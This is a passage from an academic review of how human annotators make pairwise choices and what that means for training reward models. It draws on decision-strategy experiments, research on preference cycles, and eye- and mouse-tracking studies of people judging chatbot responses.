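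Repeating the same comparison doesn't detect switching between strategies, however. An annotator who picks a new rule each time contradicts themselves as often as one who uses weighted adding with noise. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know how the responses differ. Suppose an annotator goes by accuracy half the time and by brevity half the time, and response A is more accurate but longer than response B. The annotator chooses A 50% of the time, whether it leads on accuracy by one point or eight. An annotator using weighted adding with noise would choose A more often as that lead grew.

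### Values and decision procedures

Knowing what someone would choose in every situation isn't enough to determine what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

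Preferring simple explanations to contrived ones doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and planner. By this measure, three contrived explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be: the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, wants to act exactly as they do and is perfectly rational, or wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account would be longer, because it has to specify people's many biases. Even without this conjecture, they show that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

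Suppose an annotator always picks the longer of two similarly good answers. They might value length, in which case longer answers are better. They might care about effort and take length as a sign of it, so padding would mislead them. Or they might see every pair as a tie and use length to break it, and then length shouldn't count at all. A language model should learn something different in each case, but the choices are identical, so a reward model trained on them will reward length in all three.

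More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, although *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that researchers often treat raters' biases as flaws that better auditing and data collection can fix. Different data could help. A researcher could pad one answer with filler that obviously took no effort. An annotator who values length would still prefer the padded answer, but one looking for effort would not. A "tie" button would identify the annotator who was breaking ties. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends experiments that change the situation and record how behaviour changes.

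Such experiments still depend on assumptions, for example that annotators press the tie button when they see a tie. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, plus enough data, would suffice.

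The Bradley-Terry model is a strong assumption of this kind, and under it the choice rates determine the scores up to a constant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) similarly obtains guarantees about the inferred reward by assuming Boltzmann rationality, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The paper acknowledges that this assumption doesn't capture the limits of human rationality. The impossibility result is therefore best taken as a reason to state and test these assumptions. It doesn't show that every explanation of an annotator's choices is equally believable.

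### Priorities over a whole decision rule

All of these models assume that people can judge a pair of responses without knowing what the system does elsewhere. Flanigan and Si (2026) drop that assumption in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They study decision rules, which assign an output to every input, as a chatbot assigns a response to every prompt. One person can hold several priorities about how the rule should behave. Each priority is authoritative, meaning it counts in its own right, and has its own utility function over whole rules and a weight for its importance. In their main example, the rule determines which of two groups is saved from a runaway trolley. Someone might want the rule to save as many people as possible, save their own family, and avoid disproportionately harming protected groups.

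A comparison asks about one input only. To answer it, the person has to ask what each priority would gain if the rule gave output y there instead of y′:

Δ_j = u_j(rule with y at this input) − u_j(rule with y′ at this input)

Here u_j is the utility function for priority j, and the rest of the rule stays the same. If the priority is to save the most people, the gain doesn't depend on the rest of the rule, and Flanigan and Si call the priority *perfectly separable*. Proportionality is *inseparable*, meaning that the gain is positive under some rules and negative under others. This is because whether proportionality favours sparing a group depends on how that group fares in other cases. Egalitarianism, which favours whoever is worst off, and equal treatment of similar cases are also inseparable. A chatbot user, for example, might want women and men to appear equally often as doctors in its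 stories. That preference doesn't favour a female or a male doctor in a single story until the user knows about the other stories.

Flanigan and Si show how this can affect learning, using an example with two identical goods and two recipients, a and b. An egalitarian wants the first good to go to a if the second goes to b, and to b if the second goes to a. In their model, a person deciding who gets one good gives equal weight to both possible recipients of the other, so these two reasons cancel and egalitarianism has no effect on the answer. Suppose the person gives egalitarianism a weight of 0.9 and family loyalty a weight of 0.1, and a is a relative. Their answers favour a for both goods, so a standard learner infers that only family matters and gives both to a. By the person's own weights, giving both goods to a scores 0.1, while giving one to each recipient scores 0.95. Flanigan and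 Si prove that no learner can recover the weight on egalitarianism from these comparisons.

An inseparable priority can also produce misleading choice data. Suppose the person's only priority is that a should get 60% of the goods and b 40%. With two goods, giving one to each comes closest. But the worst outcome is that a gets nothing, so when the person considers each good without knowing about the other, giving it to a seems better. The learner again gives both goods to a, this time with a perfect fit to the data.

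These results depend on people treating every possible background alike. Real annotators may have some idea of what a system usually does and answer accordingly. For example, someone who knew the second good had gone to b would pick a for the first. This suggests showing people several outputs together, or asking about whole rules, when a priority concerns the overall pattern.

### Conflict and indifference

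The other part of Flanigan and Si's model concerns people who can't decide. For each comparison, it adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. If the combined total is below a threshold, the person is *indifferent*, as when a trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If the total is high enough but the difference between the two sums is too small a share of it, the person is in *conflict*, as when the trolley will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers. Otherwise, the person has a clear preference.

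Suppose both thresholds are 0.25. In one comparison, the evidence is 0.40 for the first option and 0.35 for the second. The total is 0.75 and the difference is 0.05, which is less than a quarter of the total, so the person is in conflict. In another, the evidence is 0.06 and 0.01. The difference is again 0.05, but the total is only 0.07, so the person is indifferent. A standard model uses only the difference, so with the noise level from Flanigan and Si's simulations, it predicts that the person chooses the first option 62% of the time in both comparisons.

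Flanigan and Si prove that score-based models, including Bradley-Terry, are exactly the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable and both thresholds are zero. When priorities are separable, each contributes a fixed amount for each output at a given input, so the weighted contributions add up to one score. When both thresholds are zero, the choice depends only on the difference between scores, and a smaller difference just makes the choice noisier. The annotator with fixed weights for accuracy, completeness and brevity fits this special case.

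How often people's choices fall outside this special case is an empirical question. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of 20 interviews about kidney allocation, but indecision alone doesn't show that a person's choices depart from the model.

### What forcing a choice costs

To estimate how much ignoring indecision harms preference learning, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing among candidates with five features each. People had one separable priority for each feature. The learner knew the features but not their weights, assumed the Bradley-Terry model, and chose informative questions as it went. People followed that model when they had a clear preference. When they were in conflict or indifferent, they flipped a coin, followed the most important priority that favoured one option, or picked the candidate more like themselves.

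The estimated weights suffered considerably, with errors of 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, averaged over 40 sets of true weights. When people fell back on their most important priority, the learner gave that priority too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs. The effect on decisions depended on the measure:

| What people did when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
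| Used their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is a share of the typical gap in value between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the value lost on the learner's worst possible mistake, as a share of the largest possible gap. Average losses were small because the estimated weights still pointed in roughly the right direction, and most decisions aren't close enough for moderate errors to change the outcome.

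The second row is a mixture of strategies, with weighted adding for clear cases and a lexicographic rule for hard ones. A single score worked well on average. This is some evidence that switching strategies doesn't always ruin a reward model, but the conditions were favourable, with five known features and a score that was correct whenever people had a clear preference. The worst case may be more relevant to language models, since training favours responses with unusually high scores, which can include responses that are scored wrongly.

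### Indecision as data

Letting people say that they can't decide avoids these distortions and can also provide information that a forced choice doesn't. Suppose a person has two priorities that pull equally hard in opposite directions, so that only their weights matter. Without noise, a forced choice for the first option shows only that the first priority's weight is above 0.5. A report of conflict, with the threshold at 0.25, shows that the weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, a range half as wide.

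In Flanigan and Si's simulations with both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used reports of indecision got its weight error below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2, after about 25 questions. A learner given only forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. After 25 questions, the average loss was 0.03% with the reports and 1.2% without them.

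Discarding the undecided comparisons gave an error of 0.34 after 100 questions, which was worse than forcing a choice. The discarded comparisons were not a random sample, and those in which the priorities nearly balanced would have been especially informative about the weights. Letting people distinguish conflict from indifference, instead of using one "can't decide" answer for both, made almost no difference. The learner did about as well when it had to estimate the thresholds. Forced choices worked better only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about nearly everything.

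The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision to avoid effort, and that the gains could be smaller if the learner didn't select its questions. The second limitation matters for reward models because most preference datasets are fixed in advance. Developers can still use ties in such datasets if annotators recorded them. For example, *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties and used it to train language models.

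None of this recovers an inseparable priority that has no effect on individual comparisons. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, turning each description into a utility function, and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. The translation could introduce errors. Even a perfect translation wouldn't be enough for a priority like egalitarianism in the example with two goods, because its weight would have to be estimated from questions about more than one decision at a time.

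## Laboratory experiments on choices between options with several attributes

A person's final choice often fits several decision rules, but the rules require different information. Weighted adding needs the value of every attribute for every option, while a lexicographic rule may need only one attribute. Psychologists have therefore tried to identify people's strategies by recording what they look at before they choose. Researchers could also ask people how they decided, but *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation* notes that people may lack access to their own thought processes and may forget or invent reasons.

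### Watching people search

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, used the computer program Mouselab, which hides each piece of information in a labelled box. A box opens when the participant moves the cursor into it and closes when the cursor leaves. The program records which boxes participants open, in what order and for how long.

Sixteen students at Duke University used it to choose among sets of four gambles. Each gamble had four possible outcomes, each with a prize between 1 cent and $9.99. The outcomes had the same probabilities in all four gambles, so the probabilities worked like the weights of four criteria and the prizes like marks on those criteria. At the end, each student played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

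In half the sets the four probabilities were similar, and in the other half they were very unequal. Students saw every set twice, once with no time limit and once with a 15-second limit. Each student made 40 choices in random order, so the experiment could detect one person changing strategy from one choice to the next.

Payne and colleagues measured the direction of search by counting two kinds of move between boxes. A move to another prize of the same gamble suggests the person is evaluating that gamble as a whole. A move to the same outcome in a different gamble suggests the person is comparing gambles on one criterion. The index is the number of moves within a gamble minus the number within an outcome, divided by their sum. It runs from −1 to 1. A student who makes 6 moves within gambles and 14 within outcomes scores −0.4.

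| Average per choice | No limit | 15 seconds | Similar probabilities | Unequal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 28.9 | 23.8 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 34% | 44% |
| Direction of search | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.37 |

Unequal probabilities had the clearest effect on the direction of search. When one outcome is much more likely than the others, comparing the gambles on that outcome is almost enough to choose between them, and the students did this more. The time limit mainly made them look at less information and work faster. It shifted the direction of search by only 0.06, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

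A second experiment, with ten students and a 25-second limit, gave similar results. The limit cut the number of boxes opened from 37.3 to 23.2 but had no detectable effect on the direction of search, while unequal probabilities moved the index from 0.12 to −0.13. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change their decision rule only if that isn't enough. This order is plausible, but it is inferred from comparing two small groups of students.

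Payne and colleagues cite work from 1976 in which people used more shortcuts as the number of alternatives grew. In their own study, they varied that number only in a computer simulation, which counted the elementary steps each rule needs, such as reading or comparing values. Weighted adding took an average of 28 steps for two options with two criteria and 400 for eight options with eight criteria. An annotator usually compares two responses, so the number of criteria and the length of the text probably matter more than the number of options. Pachur reports that people also rely more on non-compensatory strategies when they have to do a second task at the same time.

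People don't always adapt well to time pressure. In *When time is money*, participants' expected payoffs fell the longer they took to choose. They generally adjusted to this pressure, but their expected payoffs were lower when the goal was to choose accurately than when it was to save effort.

### Does a change in search change the choice?

The direction of search narrows down the possible rules but doesn't identify which one a person is using. A student who compares gambles outcome by outcome could be following a lexicographic rule, tallying, or adding up weighted differences. Adding up weighted differences can lead to exactly the same choices as weighted adding.

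Even a real change of rule may have little effect on how good the choices are. Payne and colleagues ran ten decision rules on thousands of randomly generated problems. They scored each rule from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for choosing as weighted adding would. When the weights were similar and some options could be worse than others on every attribute, adding up attribute values without weighting them scored 0.89 with about half the effort of weighted adding. When the weights were very unequal, the lexicographic rule scored 0.90 with about 40% of the effort. Someone who switched between these two rules as the weights changed would usually choose options nearly as good as those picked by weighted adding, though not always the same ones.

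This kind of switching is also the easiest for a reward model to handle. The spread of the probabilities is a property of the whole problem, so it is the same for all four gambles. For an annotator, the equivalent would be a prompt that makes accuracy matter much more than anything else, and a reward model can take the prompt into account.

Deadlines are more troublesome because preference datasets don't usually record them. In the simulation, when a rule could use only 50 steps, the accuracy of weighted adding fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one setting because it ran out of steps before it examined every option. The accuracy of elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Hurried annotators who take shortcuts may be choosing more sensibly than if they tried to weigh everything, but their choices would follow a different rule from the one they would use with more time.

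### Weights that change with the question

The way a researcher asks a question can also change how much weight people give a criterion. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) compared choosing with matching, in which participants fill in a missing value to make two options equally good.

Suppose response A is one point more accurate than response B, and an annotator says B would have to be three points briefer to make up for it. That answer implies that accuracy has three times the weight of brevity. If the annotator then has to choose between A and that version of B, the same weights imply that the annotator should choose each about equally often. In experiments, however, people tend to choose the option that is better on the more important criterion, a pattern psychologists call the prominence effect.

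Persson and colleagues, in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, found this effect in choices between medical treatments. Their 1,348 participants were members of the Swedish public and international experts on setting health-care priorities. Participants first adjusted the treatments until they considered them equally good, then had to choose between one with a lower health risk and one with a lower cost. The public chose the lower health risk 92% of the time and the experts 84%.

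These percentages don't measure how far the weights moved, because the participants had already matched the options and even a slight shift in weight could decide nearly every choice. A habit of breaking ties by the more important criterion, which is a lexicographic rule that applies only to close cases, could have the same effect.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* offers a broader explanation. Choosing is a qualitative task, which people can do by asking which option is better on the main criterion. Matching requires a quantity, so people have to work out a trade-off. In the paper's experiments, people favoured the option better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or named an amount of money equal in value. Results for rating scales fell in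 between.

A reward model trained on comparisons could therefore give the most important criterion more weight than one trained on ratings from the same people. A single score can represent either set of weights. The choices in a comparison dataset may all be consistent with one another, and so give no sign that a different question would have produced different weights. The experiments don't show which weights are closer to what people want. Matching makes the trade-off explicit, but it requires people to give a number they may never have thought about.

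### The dispute over cycles

Cycles would be stronger evidence against a single score, because no set of scores can represent them. Tversky designed the best-known experiment to produce them in 1969. It used five gambles, which Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, later repeated with prizes in 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
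| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $28.00 | $26.60 | $25.20 | $23.80 | $22.40 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning as a sector of a wheel. The chances look almost the same for neighbouring gambles, so someone who ignores small differences in chance picks the larger prize and prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e. The difference in chance between a and e is too large to ignore, so the same person may pick e over a, which completes a cycle. A rule that compares prizes only when the chances are close is called a lexicographic semiorder.

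Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to such cycles. Each chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. Tversky concluded from their majority choices that consistent and predictable cycles do occur.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that majorities can form a cycle even if the person's preferences are transitive at every moment, as with the earlier annotator who picks one of three criteria at random each time. They propose a different test. Suppose a person's ranking changes from one occasion to the next, with x above y 90% of the time and y above z 90% of the time. Each of these fails 10% of the time, so both must hold at least 80% of the time, and x is then above z as well. In general, if the ranking is transitive on every occasion,

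P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1

This condition is called the triangle inequality. For up to five options, choice rates that satisfy it for every set of three can always come from a mixture of transitive rankings.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, six had choice rates that broke the condition, but only one broke it by more than chance could easily explain. In 107 datasets that pooled choices across people, they found four significant violations, about what chance would produce. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and 20 choices per pair. The only significant violations came from one student, in two of the three sets. Simulations suggested that the test would catch about 77% of possible violations drawn at random, so a lack of data probably doesn't fully explain why they found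 so few.

The objection is strong against cycles, but it doesn't support using a single score. It explains the apparent cycles by supposing that the same person ranks the options differently on different occasions, as someone who switches between transitive rules would. The annotator with two rules described earlier, who picks X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 66% and X over Z 66%, passes the test because 0.66 is greater than 0.90 + 0.66 − 1 = 0.56. Yet the best Bradley-Terry scores were wrong by 13 percentage points on every pair. The test also can't distinguish a change of rule from a change of weights or circumstances. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a professor who always meets a student at the nearest of three places but teaches in a different building each day. If the data record the building, one rule explains all the professor's choices.

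### Changes of rule over time

The triangle inequality can also miss cycles. Suppose a person's preferences form a cycle a third of the time, form the reverse cycle a third of the time, and follow the ranking X, Y, Z the rest of the time. The two cycles cancel out in the overall choice rates, so the rates satisfy the inequality. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, therefore looked at patterns of answers instead of overall rates.

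Birnbaum's gambles paid a prize that depended on the colour of a marble drawn from an urn, with three equally likely colours. One set of three was:

| Gamble | First colour | Second colour | Third colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $12 | $12 | $2 |
| Y | $8 | $8 | $8 |
| Z | $20 | $4 | $4 |

Tallying means counting the colours on which each gamble pays more. X beats Y on two colours, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so tallying produces a cycle.

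Birnbaum tested 24 students and excluded two whose answers looked random. The students completed 30 short sessions online within two hours, and each session included every pair twice. Birnbaum assumed that true preferences stay fixed within a session, so if someone answers the same question differently the second time, one of the answers is a slip. If people slip with probability e, their two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). The median participant gave the same answer both times in 90% of cases, which corresponds to a slip rate of about 5%. Birnbaum could then use the estimated slip rates to work out how often each person's underlying preferences formed a cycle.

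For 20 of the 22 students, the most common pattern was transitive. But seven showed significant evidence of cycles at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their true preferences changed. One followed the tallying pattern about 95% of the time. Another made mostly cautious choices at first, then gave the tallying answer to every question about all four sets of gambles in the last eight sessions. Over the whole experiment, this student's choice rates satisfied the triangle inequality in every set.

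That student's change is hard for a reward model to handle because the questions stayed the same while the answers changed. The other students' preferences also seem to have drifted. For 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart. Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent, and drift violates that assumption. Birnbaum reports that their data violate it too, although a group that included Regenwetter disputed this.

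Seven in 22 isn't an estimate of how common cyclic preferences are in general, because Birnbaum chose the four sets of gambles that had produced the most cycles in an earlier experiment. Birnbaum's estimates for the same gambles also varied a lot between the two experiments. The tallying cycle went from 11% of true preference patterns to 9%, and the reverse cycle from 33% to 5%. Because the method treats any change within a session as a slip, it can't detect people who switch rules from one question to the next, as Payne and colleagues' students seem to have done.

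### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use the speed of choices to separate preference cycles from noise. People generally decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly. Suppose someone sees the same pair 20 times and picks X 12 times, but most of the fastest choices are for Y. The person may strongly prefer Y on some occasions and weakly prefer X on the rest, so the majority for X could be misleading. The researchers infer a preference for X only if, for every cut-off time, the choices made faster than the cut-off include at least as many for X as for Y. In that case the person prefers X on average, whatever form the noise takes.

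Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles. In the first, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the second, 30 people made 200 each. They looked at loops of gambles, in which each gamble is compared with the next and the last with the first. The response times established a preference for every pair in 21% of the loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these testable loops, 19% and 14% were truly non-transitive. These make up roughly 4% and 7.5% of all loops, and the full shares could be higher because some untestable loops may also be non-transitive.

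Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles, even if the preferences vary over time. This conclusion assumes that response times reflect how far apart two options are in value. Suppose someone switches at random between three transitive rankings that together produce a majority cycle, and takes equally long over every pair. The majority option would be ahead by two to one at every response-time cut-off, so the method would indicate a cycle even though the person's ranking was transitive on each occasion. Switching between rules could therefore account for some of the 19% and 14%.

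The most frequent cycles ran in the opposite direction to Tversky's example. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, and then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize. They might have ignored small differences in prize money, or given large ones disproportionately more weight.

### Which rule each person follows

Researchers can test whether weighted adding or a lexicographic rule describes people better by giving each person choices for which the rules predict different answers. Birnbaum (2010) did this with gambles and found that few people's answers fitted any lexicographic semiorder. A model that adds up weighted prizes, usually giving the worst prize the most weight, predicted the most common patterns of answers.

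In the 2021 experiment, this model gives the worst prize a weight of one half, the middle prize one third and the best prize one sixth. For the gambles in the table above, X is then worth $7.00, Y $8.00 and Z about $6.67, so the model predicts that people prefer Y to X and X to Z. Thirteen of the 22 students showed this pattern more often than any other. Four mostly followed the pattern that results from choosing the highest average prize or from comparing only the best prizes. Two followed the pattern that results from comparing only the worst prizes.

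Weighted adding appears to describe most of the students. But Birnbaum also included pairs in which one gamble was at least as good for every colour, such as prizes of $10, $9 and $8 against $8 whatever the colour. Any weighted sum with positive weights favours the better gamble. Five of the 13 students chose the worse gamble in such pairs more than half the time, and two of them did so every time. These two gave the same answer to repeated questions 99% of the time, so they weren't being careless. A simpler rule fits both sets of answers: pick the gamble whose prizes vary least. The two rules had been impossible to tell apart on the main questions.

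### Why linear models predict judges well

Long before these experiments, researchers used simple weighted sums to predict expert judgments. They would show a doctor or an admissions officer many cases, record the judgments, and fit a linear equation that predicted them from the features of each case. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) reviews this method under the name policy capturing. The equations often predicted judgments well, even when the judges described their reasoning as full of exceptions and interactions. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such an equation a paramorphic representation, meaning that it can reproduce a judge's conclusions without describing how the judge reached them.

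Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that the weights often don't need to be accurate, because equal weights can do nearly as well as long as each feature counts in the right direction. Dawes was mainly interested in predicting outcomes, such as students' grades, but the same reasoning applies to judges. If a judge always sees more of each feature as better, most reasonable ways of combining the features will give the same result in most cases.

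Suppose two responses differ on three criteria, and the three differences are independent and follow the same bell curve. Tallying, which picks the response that is better on more criteria, then agrees with adding up the marks in 84% of pairs. A researcher who fitted a linear model to a tallying annotator could therefore get good predictions and conclude that the annotator adds up marks, even though the annotator only counts criteria and can make choices that form cycles.

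The 84% also depends on which pairs the researcher uses. In a quarter of the pairs, one response is better on all three criteria, so the two rules must agree. Without those pairs, agreement falls to 78%. Payne and colleagues found a similar but larger effect in their simulation. Tallying and a rule that takes the first acceptable option did reasonably well when some options could be worse than another on every attribute, but very poorly when such options were removed.

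Good prediction is therefore evidence that a score will be useful for similar comparisons, which is all a reward model needs for many purposes. But it is weak evidence about how people decide, and it doesn't guarantee good predictions for different kinds of pairs, as the students who chose the plainly worse gambles show. If annotators tally, the errors occur when one response is much better on one criterion and slightly worse on the other two. To find out whether they tally, a developer would need to include many such pairs.

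### From gambles to long answers

Most of these experiments gave participants the relevant facts already sorted by criterion, which annotators never get. In Mouselab, the prizes and probabilities are numbers in labelled boxes, so a participant knows what the criteria are and how much each one should count. An annotator comparing two long answers has to notice that accuracy is at issue, find the claims that might be wrong, and decide how serious an error is. Two annotators could follow the same rule and still choose differently because one missed a mistake.

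It is hard to say whether shortcuts are more common with text. Judging the accuracy of a long answer takes far more effort than reading a number, so people have more reason to skip it. But text has no columns to compare, and some of the rules in these experiments may depend on the tables.

The evidence on cycles is even harder to transfer to comparisons of chatbot responses. Researchers picked gambles that were likely to produce cycles and showed each person the same pair 20 to 60 times. With long answers, people would remember their earlier choices, and annotation datasets rarely contain repeated comparisons. The experiments show that some people's preferences can be non-transitive even in simple choices with real money at stake, but they don't provide a rate that a developer could apply to annotators' choices.

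## Experiments that record how people judge AI responses

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded which parts of the text annotators read, in what order and for how long, as they compared two chatbot answers. They did this by blurring all the text on the screen except a small window around the mouse cursor. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, contains 1,000 prompts with two responses each, from the helpfulness half of the Anthropic dataset described earlier. The 300 participants were native English speakers recruited through an online platform. Each judged ten pairs, so every pair had three annotators. A typical trial had about 350 words to read. After each choice, participants picked a reason from a list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other.

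### What annotators read and skipped

De Langis and colleagues divided each trial into the prompt and the two responses. They counted a part as re-read if the annotator left it and later returned, ignoring visits of less than a second. Annotators re-read something in 54% of trials. They went back to the response they chose in 38.4% of cases, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected response in 25.4%. When they re-read anything, they returned to their chosen response last 74% of the time, perhaps as a final check. In about 18% of cases, they went back and forth between the two responses.

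Annotators also left a lot unread. On average, the cursor rested on only 55% of the words in the responses, although even careful readers barely pause on words like "the". The skipped words were mostly near the end of a response, and annotators skipped more words in the rejected response than in the chosen one (about 22 versus 16).

The three annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.25. Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the responses more often. Those who disagreed also read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. The share of words they read had no detectable link to agreement.

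### Selective reading, carelessness or an easy choice

The skipped endings are the best sign of selective search in these data. An annotator who rejects any response with a serious error can stop reading as soon as they find one, but an annotator who weighs every criterion can also stop once the remaining text couldn't change the result. If one response is plainly bad, almost anyone would stop early, whatever their rule.

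Carelessness could also explain the unread text, and De Langis and colleagues list it alongside clear-cut decisions. A hurried annotator might read one response properly and pick it because it is the one they know, which would also leave more of the rejected response unread. If carelessness were the main cause, people who read less should disagree more, but they didn't. However, easy pairs would raise agreement among people who read little, which could hide the effect of careless annotators.

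Looking last at the chosen response is even weaker evidence of which rule a person used. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they chose between pairs of AI-generated images. Participants divided their gaze about evenly until roughly a second before they answered, then shifted towards the image they were about to pick. This happened whether or not they felt confident, so looking at an option last may just be part of choosing it. Participants switched between the images more often when they felt unsure (0.38 times a second) than when they felt confident (0.31), which fits the back-and-forth reading among annotators who disagreed. A developer could use such signs to find hard comparisons, but they don't show how people resolved them.

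People may also change their approach from one pair to the next, since few of the PreferRead annotators re-read in all ten trials or in none. But the texts changed too, so someone following the same rule throughout might have needed to check some pairs more than others. De Langis and colleagues found no link between re-reading and how similar the two responses were in meaning. Difficulty could still explain the re-reading, because two responses with nearly identical meanings can be easy to compare if one contains an obvious mistake.

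A more basic problem is that a move between two passages doesn't show which criterion the annotator is using to compare them. In the information-board experiments, a move from one box to the next showed exactly which values a person was comparing. An annotator who moves from response A to response B could be comparing their accuracy, tone or overall quality.

More detailed recordings have the same problem. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track the gaze of 59 online workers, and recorded their mouse movements, as they asked chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. They grouped the gaze paths into styles, such as reading steadily to the end, turning back partway, or barely reading. Someone who read steadily could have been tallying, weighing everything or judging by accuracy alone.

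Reading behaviour helped predict choices. Models that used only the text predicted the preferred response about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a model that used reading behaviour reached 64%. The 64% is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using the same choices they later tested on. With all the features, accuracy was 61%.

### Eye movements over good and bad responses

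Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used a dedicated eye tracker in a laboratory. Their 24 participants all had at least a master's degree. The researchers took 360 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public dataset in which volunteers had ranked chatbot responses, and selected the two responses to each prompt that were furthest apart in the ranking. Each participant judged the responses to 30 prompts and could skip prompts they didn't feel qualified to assess. They read and rated one response, then the other, and then chose between them.

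Participants spent more time per word on rejected responses, and their eyes stopped on the words more often, though the differences were small (about 0.2 standard deviations). The "chosen" and "rejected" labels came from the original volunteers, and participants themselves preferred the "rejected" response in 42% of trials. The result is therefore mostly about how people read responses that others had ranked low, and does not establish that people slow down when they find something wrong.

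Some of the difference probably comes from the wording. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used a model trained on ordinary reading to predict reading times from the text alone. It also predicted longer reading times for the rejected responses, although the difference in total reading time was smaller than in the real data.

These participants also never had both responses on the screen while reading, so comparing them criterion by criterion would have been harder than in PreferRead, where both were visible.

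### Swapping the chosen response

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone else changes their choice. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from the same Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. In four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. The page did not show the other response or indicate whether the displayed text had originally been A or B.

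Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the first such experiment, in 2005, people who had chosen between photographs of faces noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

One participant chose a response that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" by the brightness of Venus. The justification page instead showed a response that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Such cases were a minority, however. Wu used language models to classify every justification by the response it fitted, then checked the results manually:

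| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Fitted the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fitted the swapped-in response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

More justifications fitted the original choice than the replacement, so many participants seem to have remembered something about the response they preferred, even though they didn't object. Vague answers, such as "Good response. I like it", could come from people who had no clear preference, had forgotten it, or wanted to finish the task.

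### Whether a missed swap means there was no preference

Wu takes the result as evidence that annotators construct their preferences while answering. But someone can have a preference and still miss a swap because they forgot their choice, or notice the swap and not report it.

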